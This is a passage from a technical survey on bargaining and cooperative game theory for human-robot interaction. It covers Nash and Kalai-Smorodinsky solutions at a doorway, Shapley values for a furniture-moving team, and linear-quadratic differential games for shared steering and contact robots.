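The Kalai-Smorodinsky rule violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the building's manager decides that the person may go first in at most 60 per cent of encounters. Under Nash's rule, the person still goes first in 7/12 of encounters, which the cap allows. Under the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule, the person's share falls from 0.53 to 0.37, because the cap lowers the person's largest possible gain from 4 to 2.8. Whether this is a defect depends on whether an option that nobody was going to use should affect the division.

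An *egalitarian* rule makes the two gains equal, and a *utilitarian* rule maximizes the sum of the payoffs. At the doorway the sum is $6 + p$, so the utilitarian rule lets the person go first every time.

| Rule | Person's share $p$ | Average payoffs (person, robot) | $p$ if the robot's payoffs are doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | (3.75, 2.83) | 7/12 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 9/17 ≈ 0.53 | (3.59, 2.94) | 9/17 |
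| Egalitarian | 2/5 = 0.40 | (3.20, 3.20) | 5/7 ≈ 0.71 |
| Utilitarian | 1 | (5, 2) | 0 |

Doubling the robot's payoffs does not change the agreement chosen by the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky rules. The utilitarian and egalitarian rules, like the *max_joint* rule for social robots, need a common scale for both players' payoffs, and without one they can err in opposite directions. On the doubled scale, the utilitarian rule favours the robot, while the egalitarian rule gives the person more turns because the robot appears to gain more from each agreement.

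People compare utilities when they bargain. Narahari describes the egalitarian appeal as "you should do this for me because I am doing more for you". But a designer who uses either rule for a delivery robot has to decide how much a minute of the robot's time is worth in terms of a person's time, and should state that value openly.

Nash's rule doesn't require that decision, but its result still depends on the shape of each player's payoff function. In an example that Narahari takes from Roger Myerson's textbook, two players can share 30 million rupees. If both have utility that is linear in money, each gets 15 million. If one is averse to risk, with utility equal to the square root of the money, that player gets 10 million and the other gets 20 million. Many people are averse to risk and a robot's payoff is often linear, so Nash's rule could favour the robot even though it looks neutral.

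### What happens if there is no agreement

Every rule in the table except the utilitarian one measures gains from the disagreement point. For a disagreement point $(d_H, d_R)$ at the doorway, Nash's rule gives

$$p = \frac{8 + 2d_H - 3d_R}{12}.$$

A player who would do better without an agreement gets more from one. It also pays to make disagreement worse for the other side.

The disagreement point could be something other than the standoff. One option is the mixed equilibrium, where both players choose at random and receive about (1.67, 1.6), which reduces the person's share from 0.58 to 0.54. Another is the payoff each player could guarantee against an opponent trying to harm them, which gives the same numbers here. A third is a pure equilibrium. If everyone expects the person to walk through when talks fail, the disagreement point is (5, 2), $p$ is 1 and there is nothing left to bargain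 over.

Nash also considered players who choose their threats before they bargain. At the doorway, the person wants $2d_H - 3d_R$ to be as large as possible and the robot wants it as small as possible. The person does best by threatening to go, whatever the robot threatens, and the robot does best by also threatening to go. These threats would end in a collision, so the disagreement point is (0, 0), and under the resulting agreement the person goes first in two thirds of the encounters. Both expect to agree, so neither expects to carry out the threat.

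Narahari considers this theory suitable only when each player can commit in advance to carrying out the threat. A robot that must brake for people can't commit to going. If the person can threaten to go and the robot can only threaten to wait, the disagreement point is (5, 2) again and the person always goes first. The safety rule thus leaves the robot with no bargaining power. Most people would probably call that a good result for a delivery robot, but it follows from the safety rule rather than from the bargaining theory.

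The designer can move the disagreement point without any threats. If the designer decides that a standoff is worth 2 to the robot instead of 1, because it has no other deliveries waiting, the person's share falls from 7/12 to 1/3. The new value may be accurate, but the person at the door cannot check it. *Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* (2025) makes the choice explicit by assigning each agent a penalty for failing to agree, and has a mediator run the bargaining. It mainly considers a mediator who does not know the agents' utilities and has to work from the directions in which they want the outcome to move. This approach would suit a robot dealing with strangers, though someone would still have to set the penalties.

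### Weighted sums that engineers call cooperative

In control engineering "cooperative" often means something much simpler. *Modeling and analysis of pHRI with Differential Game Theory* combines the person's cost $J_h$ and the robot's cost $J_r$ into one,

$$J = \alpha J_h + (1-\alpha) J_r, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

and finds the pair of controls that minimises it. The result is Pareto-optimal, because any change that helped one player without harming the other would also lower the sum. Changing $\alpha$ moves the result along the Pareto frontier, towards the person's preferred outcome as $\alpha$ rises.

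The formula does not determine what $\alpha$ should be, which is a question bargaining theory addresses. In the paper's simulations, the designers vary $\alpha$ by hand, and the person's cost is lower under the cooperative controller than under the alternatives when $\alpha$ is above 0.6. At lower values, a person might reasonably refuse to cooperate on those terms.

Minimising the sum of both sides' costs with equal weights can be unfair because it ignores what each side would get without an agreement. In the cursor game from the experiments on adaptive machines, the person's cost at the Nash equilibrium is 0.144 and the machine's is 0.020. Minimising the equally weighted sum changes these to 0.040 and 0.021. The person does far better, but the machine does slightly worse than it would with no agreement, so a machine that bargained for itself would refuse. If the two instead bargain by Nash's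 rule, with the equilibrium as their disagreement point, they settle at about $h = 0.03$ and $m = 0.10$, with costs of 0.074 and 0.003. A weighted sum gives the same result with $\alpha$ at about 0.2.

At the doorway, no weight singles out Nash's solution. With weight $\alpha$ on the person's payoff, the weighted sum rises with $p$ if $\alpha$ is above 0.4, so the person always goes first, and falls if $\alpha$ is below 0.4, so the person never does. At exactly 0.4, every share gives the same sum. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023), a theoretical paper on compromise between agents with different values, suggests that problems may arise with any method that does not pick a point on the frontier directly. Once the players have chosen a point, they can work out weights that fit it. According to Narahari, the weights for Nash's solution are those that make the players' weighted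 gains equal at the point where the weighted sum is largest.

Many designers choose weights by trying a few. For a robot crossing a person's path, *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (2018) tested two ratios of human to robot cost and labelled each by who gets priority, with 1:5 favoring the robot and 2:1 favoring the person.

Other papers use "cooperative" for games in which the players make no agreement. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* (2020), a review, classes Nash and Stackelberg equilibria as noncooperative and Pareto solutions as cooperative. But Banik and Hovakimyan (2025), in *Flip Co-op*, describe "grounding shared autonomy in cooperative game theory" and then solve for Nash equilibria in their model of when a person or a machine should take over control. *Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational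 Human Behavior Estimation* likewise gives its players a "cooperative running cost" and then looks for a Nash equilibrium. The equation a paper solves is therefore a safer guide to its meaning than its title. The difference matters in cooperative steering, where a driver may be getting a negotiated compromise or only an equilibrium labelled cooperative.

### Sharing a joint result among three or more

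With more than two players, some can make a deal without the others. A *characteristic function* $v$ gives the total value $v(C)$ that each group $C$, called a *coalition*, can produce on its own. The theory usually assumes that players can transfer value to one another, like money, so a coalition's members can divide their total as they like.

Suppose Ana, Ben and a robot carry furniture for pay. The robot can't work alone. In dollars per job, the coalitions earn:

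| Ana | Ben | Robot | Ana and Ben | Ana and robot | Ben and robot | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 0 | 80 | 100 | 60 | 150 |

A division of the 150 dollars lies in the *core* if no coalition could earn more on its own than its members receive in total. *Computing the Shapley Value in Allocation Problems* (2017) describes this as a requirement of both fairness and stability, since a group that receives less than it could earn on its own has reason to leave. An equal split of 50 each is just inside the core because Ana and the robot together receive 100, exactly what they could earn without Ben.

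Every division in the core gives the robot at least 10 dollars, even though it has no use for money. If the robot got nothing, Ana could demand 100 dollars, which she and the robot can earn together, and Ben could likewise demand 60. These demands add up to 160 dollars, but there are only 150 to divide. In practice the robot's share would go to its owner, who therefore has bargaining power. If Ana owned the robot, they would be one player and the game would be different.

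The *Shapley value* is a single division of the gains in which each player receives the average of what they add. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) explains it by having the players join one at a time, in every possible order. In each order, a player receives the increase in value that their arrival causes.

| Order of joining | Ana adds | Ben adds | Robot adds |
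|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben, robot | 40 | 40 | 70 |
| Ana, robot, Ben | 40 | 50 | 60 |
| Ben, Ana, robot | 60 | 20 | 70 |
| Ben, robot, Ana | 90 | 20 | 40 |
| Robot, Ana, Ben | 100 | 50 | 0 |
| Robot, Ben, Ana | 90 | 60 | 0 |
| Average | 70 | 40 | 40 |

The averages always add up to the total, which is 150 here. Ben can earn something alone and the robot can't, but they receive the same amount because the robot adds more than Ben does when it joins a team. A player's value can also be negative. *Split-Merge Dynamics for Shapley-Fair Coalition Formation* (2026) interprets a negative value to mean that the player is a net burden on the coalition or that the coalition treats the player unfairly. A robot that mostly blocked the stairs would be a net burden.

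This division lies in the core, but in some games the core is empty. If any two of the three players could earn 120 dollars and the third added nothing, the Shapley value would give each player 40. Any two could then leave and take 60 each, but the one left out could offer one of them more than 60 to switch partners.

### Side payments and the coco value

The *coco value*, short for cooperative-competitive value, is a solution for two-player games in which the players can transfer money to each other. Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced it in 2013. They split a game into a common-payoff game, in which both players receive the average of their two payoffs, and a zero-sum game, in which each receives half of their own payoff minus the other's. The players cooperate fully in the first game and compete fully in the second, and each player's coco value is the sum of their payoffs from the two.

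At the doorway, the two players' average payoff is highest, at 3.5, when the person goes first. In the zero-sum part, both players go, and the value is 0. The coco value is therefore 3.5 for each player. They reach it if the person always goes first, receives 5, and transfers 1.5 to the robot.

The answer depends on the payoffs being in the same currency. If we double the robot's payoffs, the robot should go first every time and pay the person 3. It is also unclear how a passer-by would pay a delivery robot for the right to walk through a door. Payments are easier to imagine between companies whose robots share a warehouse.

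### Ad-hoc coalitions of people and robots

In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Ad-hoc Coalitions in Human-Robot Societies*, Chakraborti, Meduri and colleagues ask how a person and a robot with separate tasks can team up without planning it beforehand. In their search-and-rescue example, a human commander wants to treat casualties in one room and the robot wants to deliver a medical kit there. Both plan to use the nearest kit. If the commander takes it first, the robot must fetch another kit from farther away, switch to another goal, or fail. If they plan together, one kit can serve both.

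Each player in this game chooses a goal as its action. A player's payoff is the reward for the goals achieved minus the cost of that player's part in the plan. To calculate a coalition's cost, the model merges the two players into a "super-agent" that can do anything either of them can, and finds its lowest-cost plan. The person is assigned the smaller of two costs, working alone or working with the robot. This rule ensures that the coalition never leaves the person worse off, but it doesn't guarantee the same for the robot.

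This game may have no Nash equilibrium in pure actions, so Chakraborti and colleagues let the robot help only if doing so reduces its payoff by no more than the difference in payoff between its best and next-best goals. Helping then never makes the robot prefer a different goal, and an equilibrium always exists in which the robot pursues the goal that is best for it alone and the person picks the best reply.

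Under this limit, a robot whose best goal is worth 10 and whose next best is worth 7 will give at most 3 units of help. If the next best goal is worth 9.9, the robot will give at most 0.1, even if the help would save the person a hundred units. Oddly, the limit does not depend on how much the person would gain, whereas Nash's product does.

The paper's alternative is to choose the goals that maximise the sum of the two payoffs. This brings back the problem of comparing a person's payoff with a robot's, and the paper acknowledges that the robot may have reason to defect from the result. A final version treats the person as unsure how the robot plans, for example whether it merely avoids conflicts or looks for chances to help. Despite its title, the paper does not use the core or the Shapley value, and it reports no experiment with people. It offers a theory of when teams form but does not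 settle how they should share what they produce.

### What makes an agreement with a robot hold

Software can make a robot keep a bargain, but a person can usually abandon one. At the doorway, a shared signal reduces the need for enforcement. Suppose a light tells one side to go and the other to wait, and favours the person in 7/12 of encounters. Each side does best by obeying the light as long as the other does, which makes the arrangement a *correlated equilibrium*. Narahari suggests using the payoffs of correlated equilibria as the feasible set when the players cannot sign binding contracts. *Intermittent Strategic Cooperation of Two Selfish Agents on Graphs* (2026) follows this approach for two agents that help each other only at some points along their routes, and compares the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky, egalitarian and utilitarian rules for choosing among the equilibria.

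A light that assigns turns does not stop a person from going first every time and relying on the robot to brake. The arrangement also suits colleagues better than strangers, because someone who meets the robot only once gets a chance of going first rather than a fair share of turns. If that person has to wait, they may not feel compensated by the next visitor going first.

In the cursor game a signal would not be enough, because the bargain at $h = 0.03$ and $m = 0.10$ is not an equilibrium. If the machine stayed at 0.10, the person would do better by moving to about −0.10. But the machine can commit to a policy instead of a fixed action. If it follows

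$$m = 0.10 + 0.51(h - 0.03),$$

the person's own best choice is about 0.03, and the agreement holds without any promise from the person. The robot's ability to bind itself makes up for the person's inability to do so. The same ability let the machine steer people towards its own optimum in the third cursor experiment, so a person would have to trust that the designer had chosen the fair policy.

Designers often avoid bargaining by fixing a rule. *A Protocol for Validating Social Navigation Policies* (2022) includes a test scenario with a narrow doorway, where the robot has to wait outside if the person arrives first. Nobody needs to estimate a payoff, and the person can predict what will happen. However, the rule can't account for urgency, such as when the robot is carrying blood for a transfusion and the person is going to lunch.

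### Bargaining machines and real people

No published study appears to have tested a robot that divides gains with real people by Nash's solution or the Shapley value. The closest test of Nash's product used software agents. In *Combining Tree-Search, Generative Models, and Nash Bargaining Concepts in Game-Theoretic Reinforcement Learning* (2023), 129 people played 547 games of Deal or No Deal for real money. In this game, two players negotiate how to divide a set of items. Two of the agents used Nash's product to evaluate possible outcomes while planning. People paired with one of these agents, called Fair, achieved a combined score about as high as that of two people playing together. No other agent achieved this, including the second one that used Nash's product, so the product alone cannot explain Fair's result.

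*Affect-Driven Modelling of Robot Personality for Collaborative Human-Robot Interactions* (2020) describes a study in which the humanoid robot NICO made offers to 31 participants in the Ultimatum Game, where one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. NICO based its offers on a simulated mood rather than Nash's axioms.

Research on fairness in robot teams has mostly used simpler measures. *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022) calls an allocation fair if every team member gets the same number of subtasks or travels the same distance. People can see these quantities, unlike a product of utilities, but equal distances may not be equal burdens for a person and a battery-powered robot. Claure and Narcomey (2026) note that people's judgements of a robot's fairness change during an interaction, while earlier studies measured them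 only at the end. A share of 7/12 that is fair over a month may seem unfair on a morning when the robot has gone first three times in a row.

People may also bargain differently depending on who receives the machine's winnings, since someone willing to take everything from a machine might leave something for its owner. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had people exchange offers with another person or with a GPT-based agent, and added a condition in which the agent's earnings could affect another participant.

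## Shared control as a differential game

A driver and an automatic steering system keep making choices for as long as the car is moving, whereas the person and the robot at the doorway each choose once. Each one's steering changes where the car goes, and both then steer from its new position. A *differential game* models this kind of interaction. The players act continuously on one system, and differential equations describe how the system responds.

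Not every shared steering system needs a game. *Decision-Making in Driver-Automation Shared Control* distinguishes designs that follow rules from designs based on game theory. The simplest rule blends the driver's command $u_h$ with the controller's command $u_c$:

$$u_s = \eta\, u_h + (1-\eta)\, u_c.$$

The car is under full manual control at $\eta = 1$ and full automatic control at $\eta = 0$. This rule leaves out the driver's response to it, which a game model includes. At $\eta = 1/2$, for example, the car applies only half of the driver's steering input, and a driver who notices can turn the wheel twice as far.

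### The linear-quadratic game

Engineers usually start with a *linear-quadratic game*, because they can solve it with matrix algebra. The *state* $x$ is a list of numbers describing the system, such as the car's sideways position and its heading. It changes according to

$$\dot x = Ax + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2,$$

where $\dot x$ is the rate of change of $x$, $A$ describes how the system moves by itself, and $B_1$ and $B_2$ describe the effect of each player's input. Each player $i$ minimises a cost

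$$J_i = \int_0^\infty \left(x^\top Q_i x + u_i^\top R_i u_i\right) dt.$$

The matrix $Q_i$ sets how heavily player $i$ is penalized when the state is away from zero, and $R_i$ sets how heavily player $i$ is penalized for effort. Even if $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the same, this is a general-sum game, because both players benefit from a small error but each is penalized only for their own effort. Some versions also penalize each player for the other's effort.

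The solution depends on what the players can observe. With *open-loop* information, they know only the starting state, and each fixes an entire course of action in advance. With *feedback* information, they see the current state and use a rule to choose an action based on it. For a single player with a perfect model, both would produce the same movement. With two players, they can lead to different equilibria, because under feedback each player knows that changing the state will change what the other does next.

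To find the feedback Nash equilibrium, suppose that player 2 follows some fixed linear rule. Player 1 then has an ordinary control problem, and the lowest cost still to come from state $x$ has the form $x^\top P_1 x$ for some matrix $P_1$. Along the best path, whatever player 1 pays at each instant must equal the fall in the cost still to come:

$$0 = \min_{u_1}\left[x^\top Q_1x + u_1^\top R_1u_1 + 2x^\top P_1(Ax + B_1u_1 + B_2u_2)\right].$$

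Setting the derivative with respect to $u_1$ to zero gives $u_1 = -R_1^{-1}B_1^\top P_1x$, and the same argument gives player 2's rule. With $S_i = B_iR_i^{-1}B_i^\top$, substituting both rules leaves

$$A^\top P_1 + P_1A + Q_1 - P_1S_1P_1 - P_1S_2P_2 - P_2S_2P_1 = 0,$$

$$A^\top P_2 + P_2A + Q_2 - P_2S_2P_2 - P_2S_1P_1 - P_1S_1P_2 = 0.$$

These are *coupled Riccati equations*. Each contains the other player's matrix, so they have to be solved together.

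The cooperative solution in the control engineer's sense, which minimises $\alpha J_1 + (1-\alpha)J_2$, is easier to compute. One planner chooses both inputs, so there is one unknown matrix and one Riccati equation:

$$A^\top P + PA + \alpha Q_1 + (1-\alpha)Q_2 - P\left(\frac{S_1}{\alpha} + \frac{S_2}{1-\alpha}\right)P = 0.$$

The inputs are $u_1 = -\tfrac{1}{\alpha}R_1^{-1}B_1^\top Px$ and $u_2 = -\tfrac{1}{1-\alpha}R_2^{-1}B_2^\top Px$.

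### Carrying a table through the doorway

Suppose the person and the robot now carry a table through the doorway together. Let $x$ be the table's distance from the middle of the opening. Both can push it sideways, so $\dot x = u_1 + u_2$, and each has the cost

$$J_i = \int_0^\infty (x^2 + u_i^2)\,dt.$$

Here $A$ is 0 and every other given matrix is the number 1. The game is the same for both players, so $P_1 = P_2 = P$, and both coupled equations become $1 - 3P^2 = 0$. Each player's *gain*, the push it applies per unit of error, is therefore $P = 1/\sqrt3 \approx 0.577$, and each player's cost is 0.577 times the square of the initial error.

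With equal weights, the cooperative equation is $1 - 4P^2 = 0$, so $P = 1/2$. Dividing by $\alpha = 1/2$ gives each player a gain of 1. Both now push harder, so the table reaches the middle sooner, and each player's cost is only 0.5 times the squared initial error.

Both players free-ride at the Nash equilibrium. A centred table benefits both, but each player bears the full effort of its own pushing and ignores the benefit to the other. Under feedback, each also holds back because the other will push to correct any remaining error. The open-loop equilibrium separates these two effects. There each player takes the other's future pushes as fixed, so one of the two cross terms drops out of each Riccati equation and the condition becomes $1 - 2P^2 = 0$. Ignoring the other's benefit lowers the gain from 1 to 0.707, and relying on the other's reaction lowers it further, to 0.577.

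| How the two players plan | Gain of each | Cost to each, per unit of squared initial error |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback Nash | 0.577 | 0.577 |
| Open-loop Nash | 0.707 | 0.530 |
| Cooperative, equal weights | 1 | 0.5 |
| Each ignores the other | 1 | 0.5 |

In the last row, two players who ignore each other match the cooperative pair and beat the Nash pair, but only by coincidence, so the row is not an argument against game theory. Each player plans as though alone, solves $1 - P^2 = 0$ and pushes with a gain of 1. Expecting no help makes each push harder, neglecting the other's benefit makes each push less hard, and here the two effects cancel exactly. If the person weighted the table's error four times as heavily as the robot did, players who ignored each other would have gains of 2 and 1, while the equal-weight cooperative solution would give both a gain of 1.58. The match also fails if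 the table drifts away from the middle by itself. With $\dot x = x + u_1 + u_2$ and the original costs, ignoring each other gives gains of 2.41, against 1.62 for the cooperative pair.

### A driver and a machine with different paths

The two carriers at least have the same goal for the table, but a driver and an automatic steering system may have different target paths for the car. *Active front steering* adds its own steering angle to the driver's, so the car can swerve around an obstacle while the driver is trying to do something else. Developers have relied largely on test drivers to find out how drivers respond, which is slow and expensive. In *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Human Driver's Steering Interaction*, Na and Cole (2015) set out to predict the driver's response mathematically.

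In Na and Cole's model, the car moves at constant speed and obeys linear equations. The driver and the controller each have a target path. Each player's cost adds up squared steering angles and squared deviations from that player's path over the next two seconds. Every hundredth of a second, both players plan a sequence of steering actions and carry out only the first one, a method called *model predictive control*. The model assumes that the driver knows the car's dynamics perfectly, which Na and Cole consider reasonable for experts and perhaps for ordinary drivers with a lot of training in that car.

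Na and Cole define four ways in which the driver and the controller could take account of each other:

- In the *decentralised* case, each plans as though nobody else were steering.
- In the *Nash* case, each allows for the other's planned steering. Each player's best plan is a linear function of the other's plan, and substituting one function into the other gives the equilibrium.
- In the *Stackelberg* case, the driver leads. The driver knows how the controller will respond to any steering angle and builds that response into the prediction before choosing a plan.
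- In the *cooperative Pareto* case, each minimises the path errors of both players plus their own steering effort.

In the cooperative case, neither player's cost includes the other's effort. With open-loop plans, the kind that Na and Cole use, including it would not change either player's best choice, because each player's effort depends only on that player's own steering. The two plans together therefore still minimise the sum of both original costs, which is the weighted-sum solution with equal weights.

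In all three game-theoretic cases, each player needs to know the other's target path. Na and Cole suggest that a torque on the steering wheel could let the driver feel where the machine is heading. The machine has no comparable signal, so it has to infer the driver's target path from the driver's behaviour.

### The simulated conflict

In the simulation a pedestrian runs in front of a car travelling at 20 metres per second. The controller starts to steer around the pedestrian on the left, while the driver decides to pass on the right. Na and Cole kept the controller's weights fixed and varied the driver's.

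When the driver put no weight on following a path, the car followed the controller's path in both the decentralised and cooperative cases. The driver did not steer in the decentralised case but did half of the steering in the cooperative case, because a cooperative driver also works to reduce the controller's error. When the driver and the controller had equal weights, they steered in opposite directions in the decentralised and Nash cases and the car went straight ahead, with both steering angles larger in the Nash case. In the Stackelberg case the car ended up closer to the controller's path, and in the cooperative case it went straight ahead with no steering.

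A one-step game that can be solved by hand reproduces this pattern. Let the car's sideways position be $y = u_1 + u_2$, where $u_1$ is the driver's input and $u_2$ is the machine's. The driver's target is $y = 1$ and the machine's is $y = -1$. The driver's cost is $(y-1)^2 + u_1^2$ and the machine's is $(y+1)^2 + u_2^2$.

| Case | Driver steers | Machine steers | Car's position | Driver's cost | Machine's cost |
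|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Nash | 1 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stackelberg, driver leads | 0.6 | −0.8 | −0.2 | 1.80 | 1.28 |
| Cooperative | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the Nash case, each player steers further to cancel the other's steering, until both angles are twice what they were in the decentralised case and the car is still in the middle. Because their targets are opposed, each player's effort harms the other, and both do too much because neither takes that harm into account. The table problem had the opposite result, with both players doing too little because they shared a target and ignored how much their own effort helped the other.

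The Stackelberg driver knows that the machine will cancel half of any extra steering. Steering therefore achieves less for the same effort, so the driver steers less and the car ends up on the machine's side. Leading still lowers the driver's cost from 2 to 1.8, but unlike the leader at the doorway, the driver does not get the preferred outcome.

Na and Cole also tried giving the driver five times the machine's weight on sideways error. The car moved closer to the driver's path but remained well short of it. When they instead added a small penalty on error accumulated over time to the driver's cost function, the car converged on the driver's path, because the penalty for even a slight deviation grows as long as it persists. The driver prevailed because the machine's cost function had no such penalty and Na and Cole had set its weights so that drivers could override it.

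With equal weights, the car drives straight toward the pedestrian in three of the four cases. The cost functions include the two target paths but not the pedestrian, so driving straight without steering counts as the best compromise. Quadratic costs make this hard to avoid, because the sum of squared distances to two targets is lowest halfway between them. As with the two orderly outcomes at the doorway, passing on the left or on the right works if both players follow the same plan, but averaging the two leads to a collision. A controller built on this kind of game needs something outside the quadratic costs to choose a side.

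*Modelling of a Human Driver's Interaction with Vehicle Automated Steering Using Cooperative Game Theory* (Na and Cole, 2019) developed the cooperative case further in two numerical studies, again without human drivers. The simulated driver steered more strongly with the cooperative strategy than with the Nash strategy, and the car returned to straight-line driving sooner after a lane change. Cooperation had removed all steering from the equal-weight conflict, but the table example shows how it can also increase effort.

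In the 2019 model, a driver could also follow their own path more closely by giving it more weight within the cooperative goal. This makes the agreement easy to exploit. If the machine learns the driver's weight from their steering, a driver who steers as though small deviations were intolerable will stay closer to their own path than one who steers honestly. Nash's bargaining solution can't prevent this, because it also relies on the payoffs the players appear to have.

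### What drivers did in the simulator

The evidence from people is much more limited than the theory. In *Theoretical and Experimental Investigation of Driver Noncooperative-Game Steering Control Behavior* (Na and Cole, 2021), six drivers used a fixed-base simulator, whose seat and cabin do not move, while an automated controller intervened in the steering. Na and Cole fitted the weights in the Nash model to each driver's steering. The fitted model followed the trend of the drivers' steering and the car's sideways movement, and did better than the classic model of driver steering.

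*Experimental Evaluation of a Game-Theoretic Human Driver Steering Control Model* (Na and Cole, 2022) gives the clearest comparison of how well the Nash model and a conventional optimal-control model fit drivers' steering, using data from six drivers in a simulator. The Nash model fit significantly better for three drivers, and the two models were statistically equivalent for the other three. This is modest support for the Nash model, and six drivers are too few to estimate the share of drivers for whom it fits better.

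Na, Cole and Li (2022) compared two models with the steering of six people who responded to an automated controller's lane changes in a fixed-base simulator. Both models had properties of a Nash equilibrium but made different assumptions about the driver. They captured the trend of everyone's steering equally well, but were less accurate for two people who overshot and oscillated. Adding a model of the arm's muscles and nerves improved the fit, so some of the game models' error came from how arms move rather than from strategy.

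Because the two models fitted equally well, the data could not show which assumption about the driver was right. The same problem affects the comparison with the conventional model. If, in the one-step game, the machine steers −0.75 and the driver steers 0.5, the driver may be ignoring the machine and putting a weight of 1 on path error, or allowing for the machine and using a weight of only 0.4. A single manoeuvre can't distinguish these two drivers, but they would respond differently if the machine steered harder.

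The experiments also provide little evidence about which equilibrium people reach. In the 2021 paper, Na and Cole compared Nash and Stackelberg strategies in simulation but fitted only the Nash strategy to the drivers. A good fit suggests that some drivers take the machine's steering into account, but it doesn't show whether they allow only for the machine's current plan or, like the Stackelberg driver, foresee how the machine will respond to their own plan.

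*A game-theoretic driver steering model with individual risk perception field generation* adds the driver's perception of danger, which the simulated swerve around the pedestrian lacked, to a Nash steering model. It estimates perceived risk from how severe a crash injury could be and how that risk fades with distance, and evaluates the combined model in driving-simulator experiments.

### Solving the game while the car is moving

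The Riccati equations give a simple linear steering rule, but only if there are no limits on the players' steering or the car's position. A real car has a maximum steering angle and must stay on the road. When the players account for such limits, the equilibrium rule is generally nonlinear and the Riccati solution no longer applies. Numerical solvers can handle constraints and nonlinear dynamics, but they are often too slow for shared control, which requires a new solution many times a second.

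In *Approximate Feedback Nash Equilibria in Constrained Differential Games via Model Predictive Control*, Varga, Handwerker and colleagues (2026) present an approximate method that, like Na and Cole's steering model, repeatedly solves a short open-loop game, applies the first action and starts again from the new state. The players therefore respond to the current state, but within each game they treat each other's future actions as fixed, so the result is generally not the feedback Nash equilibrium.

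In the table example, planning over a horizon of length $T$, with no penalty on where the table is at the end, gives each player the gain

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt2}\tanh(\sqrt2\,T).$$

As the horizon grows, the gain approaches 0.707, the open-loop value, so looking further ahead does not bring the players to the feedback equilibrium. But at $T \approx 0.81$ the gain equals the feedback value, 0.577. W. van den Broek proposed choosing the horizon this way in 2002. It works for the table because there is only one number to match. When the state has several components, the solution consists of matrices, and adjusting one horizon may not be enough to match them.

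Varga and colleagues therefore add a penalty on the final state of each short game and tune both players' penalties along with the horizon. They judge each setting by putting the resulting matrices into the coupled Riccati equations and measuring how far the equations are from balancing. For the table, this remainder is $3P^2 - 1$, which is 0.5 at the open-loop gain and zero at the feedback gain. The tuning looks for the smallest remainder but may find only a local minimum. It also does not guarantee a stable controller, so the designer has to check stability afterwards.

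The method was tested on simulated systems whose exact feedback equilibrium can be calculated. With two state variables, the largest deviation from the equilibrium path was 0.010, compared with 0.140 when only the horizon was tuned. With four state variables, the largest deviation fell from 0.051 to 0.027, and the deviation accumulated over the whole path fell from 0.133 to 0.018.

Varga and colleagues also derived an upper bound on the deviation that a designer can calculate without simulating the movement. In the two-variable example the bound was 0.0155, not far above the actual 0.010. In the four-variable example it was 0.371, almost fourteen times the actual 0.027, which is too loose to help much in deciding whether a car will stay in its lane. Calculating the bound also requires the gains of the exact equilibrium, so the designer has to solve the coupled Riccati equations first.

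The main reason to use the method is to handle constraints, but the evidence for it is weakest on constrained problems. In the only constrained example, two players act on a lightly damped oscillator whose position and velocity must stay above fixed limits. The new controller respected the limits, while the unconstrained equilibrium strategy did not. Varga and colleagues call this a qualitative proof of concept, and they did not measure how close the movement came to a constrained feedback equilibrium. The error bound does not cover this case either. The accuracy results therefore come from problems that can already be solved with the Riccati equations.

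The best horizon and penalties depend on both players' costs, which would create a further difficulty in a car. A driver who becomes tired or alarmed may weigh path error and effort differently from one minute to the next, so the controller would have to estimate the new weights and repeat the tuning on the road.

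## Robots in physical contact with people

A *contact robot* pushes on a person's body or on something the person is holding. Examples include an exoskeleton that moves a patient's wrist and a robot that helps someone carry a table. Like an automatic steering system, it acts continuously on the same thing as the person, and it has to estimate how the person weighs error against effort. Its designer must also decide how much effort to leave to the person. A lifting robot should reduce the person's effort, but a rehabilitation robot should leave the patient some of the work, because the patient needs the practice.

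### Whose error and whose effort

Jarrassé, Charalambous and Burdet (2012), in *A Framework to Describe, Analyze and Generate Interactive Motor Behaviors*, turned this decision into a classification. Each partner has an error $e$, the distance from that partner's goal, and an effort $u$. The type of interaction depends on which of these quantities each partner tries to reduce. With the subscripts $h$ for the person and $r$ for the robot, and leaving out the weights, the main types have these costs:

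| Type | Person's cost | Robot's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Co-activity | $e_h^2+u_h^2$ | $e_r^2+u_r^2$ |
| Collaboration | $e_h^2+u_h^2+e_r^2+u_r^2$ | the same |
| Competition | $e_h^2+u_h^2-e_r^2-u_r^2$ | $e_r^2+u_r^2-e_h^2-u_h^2$ |
| Assistance | $e_h^2+u_h^2$ | $e_h^2+u_h^2$ |
| Education, with the robot as teacher | $e_h^2+u_h^2$ | $e_h^2+u_r^2$ |

In co-activity, each partner ignores the other, which is enough when a task splits into separate parts. Jarrassé and colleagues also put an arm-wrestling robot in this class because it reduced its own error without accounting for its human opponent's actions.

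Competition, as written here, is zero-sum. Collaboration and assistance are common-payoff games, since both partners have the same cost. Jarrassé and colleagues treat them as cooperative games, but partners with identical costs do not need binding agreements, because neither can gain by leaving the plan that is best for both. In assistance, the robot's cost leaves out its own effort, so nothing in the cost limits how hard it pushes.

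The education type came from experience with stroke patients, who recover movement when they actively try to move but not when they can rely on the robot to move their arm. The teacher therefore minimizes the student's error and its own effort, but not the student's effort. Jarrassé and colleagues simulated a teacher and a student moving a one-kilogram mass together. The teacher used 0.75 times as much effort as a hard-working student and 3.59 times as much as a lazy one. Because the teacher still tries to reduce the error, a lazy student can leave most of the work to it.

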